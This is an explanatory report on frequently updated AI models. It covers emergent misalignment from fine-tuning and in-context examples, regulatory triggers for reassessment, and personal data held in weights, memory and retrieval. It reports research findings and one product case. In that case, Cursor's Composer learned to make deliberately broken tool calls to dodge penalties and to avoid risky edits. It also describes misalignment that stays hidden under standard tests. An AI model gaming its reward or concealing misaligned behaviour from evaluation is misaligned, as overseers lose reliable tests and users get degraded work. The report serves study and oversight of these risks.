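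In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it in the reasoning model o3-mini through reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score that rewarded wrong answers. When they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health examples or three quarters of the code examples were bad.

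Checking that every training example is good doesn't ensure that a fine-tuned model will behave well. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on answers that were appropriate in their context, and the models then behaved the same way in situations where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. On privacy, they rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

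Some updates are riskier than others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers derived from human-written web pages about villains and domination reliably caused emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on the pages themselves did not. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's internal representations. In all twelve settings tested, the models gave fewer misaligned answers after training to the more distant questions. A developer could take this measurement before updating a model and use it to decide which questions to test first.

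### Eight examples in the context

Bad examples in a model's context can have a similar effect without changing its weights. Afonin and colleagues reported in October 2025 that three frontier models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 2% to 17% of the time after 64 such examples, and up to 58% of the time after 256.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked it 35 unrelated questions. When the advice appeared as earlier questions and answers for the model to continue, 28.6% of its answers were misaligned after the financial examples and 31.4% after the sports ones. When the same advice appeared as documents to consult, the rates were 1.1% and 1.4%.

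The result depended on whether the prompt invited the model to continue in the same way. An instruction to continue the style of the financial documents raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68%, while the same instruction with safe documents produced none. The effect on Gemini was strongest with two to eight examples and faded in longer contexts as the model refused more often. This differs from what Afonin and colleagues found.

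Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect than Gemini, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. In a retrieval test, Gemini received a mixture of safe and harmful documents. When the prompt presented them as evidence, it gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions. When the prompt included an instruction to continue the documents' style, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. The unsafe behavior hardly spread to unrelated subjects.

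These rates show that a tester who examines only weight updates can miss a failure of the same kind. The studies used different models, questions and graders, so the rates can't establish whether one route is more dangerous than the other.

The two routes may both use something already in the model. Nadaf compared the internal activity of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model when its prompt described the speaker as reckless and as cautious. Adding the difference to the model's activity as it ran, with its weights unchanged, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Blocking that difference throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. The explanation remains tentative because the evidence comes from one model of modest size.

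### How long each effect lasts

In-context misalignment lasts as long as the examples stay in the context, but an operator can often stop it sooner without retraining the model. When Liu and colleagues added a system message that marked the block of harmful examples as untrusted evidence, the rate of misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to none of 105 answers in each test.

The effect of fine-tuning lasts until someone changes the weights again. A little more training can appear to reverse it. Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, a different subject from the one that caused the misalignment, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

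But a low score after such a repair can be misleading. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The model then passed the standard test. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, as in the insecure code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. At this rate, a tester who used the right prompt and read 100 answers would see no misaligned answers about two times in three, and would need to read about 730 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

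The gap was much larger when one dataset mixed good and bad examples. When insecure code made up 20% of the dataset, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the ordinary test and 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. Real training sets are also mixtures, so a developer that has just updated a model should test it with prompts that resemble the new data as well as with the usual questions.

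### Coding models retrained within hours

All this would be manageable if weights changed only a few times a year. Some already change several times a day. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained its Tab model on users' reactions since at least September 2025. Tab suggests the next edit, and the user accepts or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

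0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make suggestions only when it expects users to accept at least a quarter of them. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new ones. Releasing a version and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

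In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each round has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. It adjusts all the model's weights.
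3. It runs the new version through its tests, including its own coding benchmark, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

A round takes about five hours. The post describes these tests as a check that the model hasn't gotten worse, and mentions no separate test for dangerous capabilities or misalignment. Omitting those tests may be reasonable for a coding assistant, but its training is the kind of narrow training that had broad effects in the experiments on insecure code.

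The training caused Composer to misbehave in use. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken tool call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed the fall in editing through monitoring and changed the reward. Both faults came from the reward, not from malicious data, and users experienced at least some of the effects before Cursor corrected them.

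RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method for code completion. The system compares acceptance rates for the old and new models before full deployment, but by then some users have already been working with the changing model, because it trains on their reactions.

Cursor's models still learn in rounds, from large batches. Full continual learning would let a model add knowledge indefinitely without losing what it learned earlier, but forgetting remains the main obstacle. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied this problem outside language models, in models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch. There, 25 product configurations entered production over five years, and the company could not keep all the old sensor data. Methods designed to limit forgetting cut cost-related indicators by more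 than 40% compared with ordinary fine-tuning and other baselines. Developers of general chatbots seem to use saved conversations mostly to train later models, as in OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, and the chatbots' memory between sessions comes from stored notes.

### What the rules count as a change

The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run through its development, sale and use. Any later development by the provider, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle, so the Commission doesn't have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The provider must assess systemic risks continuously during that lifecycle, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. Another company that modifies the model starts a new lifecycle only if the modification exceeds the one-third compute threshold.

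This keeps a provider from treating a release as the end of its duties. It also means that no particular update triggers a full test, and the provider largely decides how often to run one. The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more specific: companies that signed its safety chapter agreed to update their risk report when a model's capabilities, tendencies or uses change materially. The code's examples are further training, new tools and more computation per answer. For their most capable models, companies generally have to update the report at least every six months.

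The laboratories' policies have moved away from counting compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure those improvements. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, relies on risk reports every three to six months, plus an account of what has changed when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

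OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, requires an assessment for every new frontier model. The requirement also covers small updates and distilled models if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. Even if the model's weights stay the same, it covers changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as releasing its weights or adding significant features, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies.

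The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach to medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and then make the planned changes without asking again. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the risks. For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the updated version still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed test set. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after release.

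Here is how the rules would probably treat some of the changes described above:

| Change | EU guidelines and code | OpenAI's 2025 framework | FDA plan, if the software were a medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small retraining every five hours | Same model; an updated report if the risks change materially | A new assessment only if capabilities rise unexpectedly | Allowed if the plan covers it and each version meets the limits |
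| A powerful new tool, with the same weights | An updated report if the change is material | A new assessment if the old one no longer reasonably applies | New permission if the change is significant and the plan leaves it out |
| Much longer reasoning | The code names it as an example | Not named, but arguably a change in how the company offers the model | The same as for a new tool |
| Notes building up in memory | Not named; covered if behaviour changes materially | Not named | Hard to plan for, because every user's notes differ |

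### Weight updates or measured change

A trigger based on weight updates has the advantage that a developer can't dispute whether it has occurred. It also covers updates that look harmless, and the experiments with well-behaved training data suggest that this is necessary. But a five-hour cycle produces more than 400 versions in three months. If a thorough test takes a week, the company will have released more than 30 newer versions before the results arrive. Cursor is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. If a thousand customers each had their own weights, updated on the same schedule, there would be nearly 5,000 new versions a day.

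Outsiders can't easily check whether this trigger has been met. Liu and colleagues recorded the date of every test they ran on commercial models because a model's weights can change while its public name stays the same.

A trigger based on measured change would cover memory, tools and longer reasoning as well as retraining, and would exempt updates that make no difference. Its weakness is that someone has to run a quick test to find out whether further testing is due. That quick test has to be good, and a single overall score isn't enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in what they did wrong. An update that made a model less abusive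 but more deceptive might therefore leave its overall score unchanged.

The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose a company updates its model every five hours and rejects any version that scores more than one percentage point below the previous one on a safety test. If each update lowers the score by a tenth of a point, every version passes, but the score falls by about 14 points in a month. If the company instead compared each version with the last one that had a full assessment, it would detect the decline after 11 updates, or a little over two days.

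Measuring a model's internal activity may give earlier warning of problems than testing its answers. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity linked to a "toxic persona". It became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment on their test. But they were looking for a known problem, and the same measurement might not reveal a new one.

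It is probably best to use both triggers, for different amounts of testing. After every weight update, the company would run a short automatic test that includes prompts resembling the new training data. It would repeat the full assessment when that test shows a material change from the last fully assessed version, when the company adds a powerful tool, a memory or a much larger reasoning budget, and after a fixed period even without such changes. A full assessment would have to record the whole configuration, because results for a model with an empty memory and no tools are weak evidence of how the same weights behave with tools and stored memories.

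Someone still has to decide how much change is material. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on this before the device learns from new data. This works for a stroke detector because it has one task and doctors can establish the right answer. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of tasks, but a regulator could still agree limits with the developer in advance for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Under the laboratories' own frameworks, the company that wants to release an update also judges whether the model has changed enough to need another assessment.

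## Personal data in weights, stored memory and retrieval

The conversations that companies use to retrain their models contain many personal details. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for a copy of the data it has about them, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, have the data deleted. Companies can meet these requests far more easily for data in a database than for data in a model's weights, and European authorities have disagreed about whether the law requires them to do so for weights.

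### One back injury in three places

Suppose the engineer who found the cracks in the bridge hurts her back. She asks a chatbot about exercises, giving her name and employer, and the provider later trains a model on the conversation. The chatbot also writes "has a back injury" in a memory file that it reads in her later sessions. Her employer, the council, adds her sick note to a database that its AI assistant searches when managers ask questions.

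The chat log is an ordinary record until training begins. The engineer can download or delete it. Deleting it keeps it out of future training runs but doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. A single conversation probably leaves nothing in the model that anyone could recover, but she can't easily check. If she asks the chatbot about herself, the answer may come from the weights, her memory file or a web search, or the model may invent it.

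The memory file is easier to inspect, because the provider can show her the note and let her change it. The note may still be wrong, for instance if she was asking on behalf of her father. Deleting the conversation may leave the note in place. OpenAI, for example, stores ChatGPT's saved memories separately from chats. If the chatbot can search old chats too, she has to delete both the note and the conversation.

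The best guide for the council's database is DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), joint guidance from Germany's data protection authorities. To delete the sick note, the council has to remove the original document and its database entries, which it can find directly. It can also restrict retrieval of the note to the personnel department, whereas nobody can restrict parts of a model's weights to particular users.

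When a retrieved document conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model may ignore the document. The DSK also warns that a system may combine personal data from the database with data in the weights, possibly without the answer showing it. For example, the council's assistant might connect the sick note with news reports about the bridge.

| Place | Access | Correction | Deletion | What can go wrong |
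|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Download | Rarely useful, since it records what she typed | Delete the chat | A model may already have learned from it |
| Weights after training | No reliable method | More training, with uncertain results | Retraining, or imperfect unlearning | The model may reveal or invent details to any user |
| Memory file | Read the notes | Edit them | Delete the notes and the chats behind them | A wrong note can affect unrelated answers |
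| Search database | Search for her name | Replace the document | Delete the document and its entries | The wrong colleague may see it, or an old copy may remain |

### Whether weights contain personal data

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model's weights contain no personal data. A model splits names into tokens and learns how tokens relate to one another. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the argument that a model therefore lacks "the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* reports that the authority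 concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, and that people can exercise their rights only over a system's inputs and outputs. Under this view, the engineer could have her chat deleted but could not demand a change to the weights.

The evidence on memorisation seriously weakens this argument. Some models can reproduce long passages of a novel even though the text was split into tokens, so tokenisation doesn't rule out that they also store a sentence about a person. The data protection authority in Baden-Württemberg took a different view that October. It noted that people may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

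In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that anonymity should be assessed case by case (EDPB, 2024). According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract that data with queries.

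*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, gives a reason for judging each application separately. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, so the test is whether a user is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that does so. People can ask a public chatbot anything, while a model that only sorts invoices may never receive such a prompt. As with copyright, the same weights could contain recoverable data about a famous mayor and none about the engineer.

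The Hamburg authority seems to have abandoned its position. Pesch (2025), citing two independent sources, reports that it did so explicitly at a Cologne court hearing on Meta's AI training. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, the court accepted Meta's legal basis for training on public posts and refused to block it. In July, Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data. The DSK guidance leaves open whether weights count as personal data, but confirms that people have rights over prompts, outputs, documents and databases either way. It describes the exercise of rights inside models as "largely unsolved".

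Unlawful training can also affect later users of a model. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains that the EDPB separates a model's development from its deployment. A company that deploys another company's model is expected to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the finished model is truly anonymous, however, unlawful training does not make its use unlawful. The DSK adds that connecting an unlawfully trained model to a database does not make the original training lawful, though it may reduce some of the risks.

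### The digital omnibus

Companies that train on personal data without consent usually rely on "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's six legal bases. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November, set out three conditions. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, it must have no less intrusive way of achieving it just as effectively, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, suggest that developers skip websites that clearly oppose scraping. A publisher's opt-out signal could therefore count in a privacy case as well as a copyright one.

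In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an article on AI, Article 88c, to the GDPR as part of a package called the digital omnibus. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, it would have recognised both developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, subject to a balancing test and an unconditional right to object. Member states opposed the article in April 2026, and Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In September, IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) criticised a compromise text for mentioning AI only in a recital, an explanatory passage without the force of an article. The same month, ETUCE, a federation of teachers' unions, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) to a leaked text that brought the article back as Article 88bis.

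The member states agreed on their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Article 88bis would allow companies to rely on legitimate interest for both developing and operating AI. The provider that trained on the engineer's chat and the council that retrieved her sick note could in principle use the same legal basis.

Health data would have a narrower exception. Developers could not collect it deliberately, but the exception would cover small amounts that ended up in training data by accident. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. The law would therefore accept an output filter when the data could not be removed from a model's weights.

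noyb's *AI*, a statement by an Austrian privacy group, calls the article a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any processing for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen reads it as keeping the balancing test, which is part of the provision it refers to. That reading fits the text better, although naming AI in the law would make it harder for a regulator to reject a company's reasons. The group is on firmer ground in its complaint that the added safeguards only repeat duties that already exist. The right to object also looks weaker than in the Commission's version, because under the existing GDPR a company can refuse most objections if it has compelling grounds.

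Article 88bis is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, after which the two institutions must negotiate. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described Parliament's camps as still far apart in October. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that member states also rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 compliance professionals in Irish finance opposed using personal data for AI without consent. The sample is small and covers only one industry.

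### Unlearning and output filters

The surest way to remove the engineer's conversation from a model is to retrain the model without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2019) proposed reducing the amount of retraining by dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. With 20 parts, one deletion would mean repeating about a twentieth of the training. But each model would learn from much less text, which makes the method unattractive for large language models.

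Other methods adjust the finished model. The simplest reverses the sign in the training formula from the opening section, so that the model becomes worse at predicting the unwanted text:

new weight = old weight + step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

Too many of these steps ruin the model, so most methods also train it to keep answering other questions as before. *MUSE* (Shi et al., 2024) tested eight methods on models with 7 billion weights, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced verbatim recitation, but only one kept the model from giving strong clues about which texts it had been trained on. The methods also often damaged the model's general ability and coped badly with repeated removal requests, which a provider with millions of users would receive.

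Some information that a model seems to have unlearned can return by accident when its weights are rounded to save memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general ability. The treated models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, but 83% after ordinary rounding to four bits per weight. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, so rounding can undo the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.43 to 0.41, both values round to 0.4 at the nearest tenth.

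In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that were supposed to have forgotten a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on other, unrelated facts from the set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more robust method, distillation, which trains a partly randomised copy of a model on the outputs of the unlearned version. The copy learns the wanted abilities without much of what unlearning was meant to remove. The method resisted recovery of the removed material about as well as retraining on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. That is still far too much computation for one person's request.

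An output filter blocks certain answers without changing the model's weights. According to a complaint noyb filed in 2024, a public figure asked OpenAI to correct a wrong date of birth, and the company replied that it could only block answers about him, which would also hide accurate information. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, because ChatGPT had falsely said he murdered two of his children. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web for people's names and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

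A good filter would prevent most of the harm to the engineer, because other users would not learn about her back. But it works only while the provider keeps running it, and a user may get around it with a different spelling or language. It can also block answers about other people with the same name. Like a copyright filter, it offers little protection once the weights are public.

### Orders to delete models

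American regulators have sometimes avoided the problem of selective removal by making companies delete whole models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained such orders mostly in settlements over deception or children's privacy:

- **Everalbum, 2021.** The photo app had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts. It had to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or face data.
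- **WW International, 2022.** The company, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected data from children under 13 through its Kurbo app without proper parental consent. It had to destroy algorithms derived from the data and pay $1.5 million.
- **Ring, 2023.** The maker of home cameras had let staff and contractors watch customers' private videos. It had to delete models derived from the videos it had unlawfully reviewed.
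- **Rite Aid, 2023.** The pharmacy chain had used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It had to delete the images and the algorithms built from them.

In these cases the FTC didn't have to show that anyone could recover a particular face or a child's data from the weights, because the orders depended on how the company had obtained or used the data. Such orders are therefore easier to obtain than ones based on extraction, and they remove the benefit of breaking the rules. The models were specialised, and a company could do without them or rebuild them. Deleting a general chatbot over one batch of conversations would cost far more, so a regulator would probably hesitate unless the improper data made up a large share of the training set. Everalbum's order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, which might also include a student model distilled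 from one the order covered.

Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, European authorities can similarly order a company to erase unlawfully processed data or, where that is not possible, the model itself.

### What providers' terms allow

The table describes terms that the three companies had published by early 2026. They revise these terms often.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
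|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumers' chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | If the user allows it; the prompt introduced in 2025 had the permission switched on | Yes, on a sample, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Retention for consumers | Until the user deletes a chat, then normally up to 30 days | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read |
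| Memory for consumers | Saved notes and past chats; the user can switch off both | A summary of past chats, which the user can edit | Past chats; the user can switch this off |
| Business customers | No training by default | No training by default | No training outside a Workspace customer's organisation without permission |

Anthropic's position changed the most, since before August 2025 it did not train on consumers' chats by default. Google's developer terms allow it to use material from the free version of its Gemini programming service to improve its products, and human reviewers may read that material. Google does not use material from the paid version to improve its products. A small company that tests a customer-service bot on the free version therefore doesn't get the protection that "business terms" might suggest.

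### What "no training" leaves open

A provider can still store a user's chats if she opts out of training. Google keeps Gemini chats for up to 72 hours even when the "Keep Activity" setting is off. A court order can also prevent deletion. For several months in 2025, an order in copyright litigation in New York required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that consumers had deleted.

People may also read the chats. Providers check conversations for abuse, and Anthropic keeps those that violate its usage policy for up to two years. It can also use flagged conversations to train the models that detect misuse, even if the user has opted out of training. If an OpenAI user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up, the company may train on the whole conversation.

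Companies can personalise content and advertising without updating a model's weights. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users. It chose them based partly on the current conversation and past chats, but said it did not give conversations to advertisers. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertising in most countries. The engineer could start seeing advertisements for back supports even if no model was trained on her chat.

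Evaluation is the least visible use of a user's chats. A developer can run saved questions through two versions of a model and release the one that answers better. The questions then affect which weights everyone receives, even though nobody trained on them in the ordinary sense. A developer might also have a model write practice questions based on a user's chat and train on those. A promise limited to "your content" might not cover this.

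A more useful promise would list each use separately and set a time limit for storage. Business contracts often come closer to this than consumer settings do, because large customers can negotiate the terms.

### Persistence and reach

Privacy, too, usually depends more on how long data lasts and who can receive it than on whether weights change. For example, the council could show the engineer's sick note to every manager without updating any weights.

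Some regulators already reason this way. Bavaria's data protection authority (BayLfD) advises in *AI in a nutshell 1* that internal information need not reach other users of the same model if the retrieval system keeps customers strictly separate. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), written for a privacy treaty that extends beyond the EU, assess risks in the model separately from those in the wider system. According to Rijo's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026), a later draft lists the indefinite storage of conversations by memory features as a risk. The responsible committee planned to adopt the guidelines in November.

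Personal data can be less likely to be disclosed if it is used for training than if it is stored in a search database. A model trained on trillions of tokens will probably never output a single mention of someone's back injury, while a search database is built to find such details. An operator that moved personal records from a training set to a badly protected database could make disclosure more likely.

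Weights still need separate treatment because mistakes in them are hard to correct. If the council discovers that the wrong managers have access to the sick note, it can fix the permissions that afternoon and check who opened it. A provider that discovers health data in a trained model has no comparable fix. The provider therefore has to check training data before updating the weights, when it can still delete the engineer's chat or remove her name from it. For retrieval and memory, the more important safeguards are access controls, time limits and a delete function that covers every copy.
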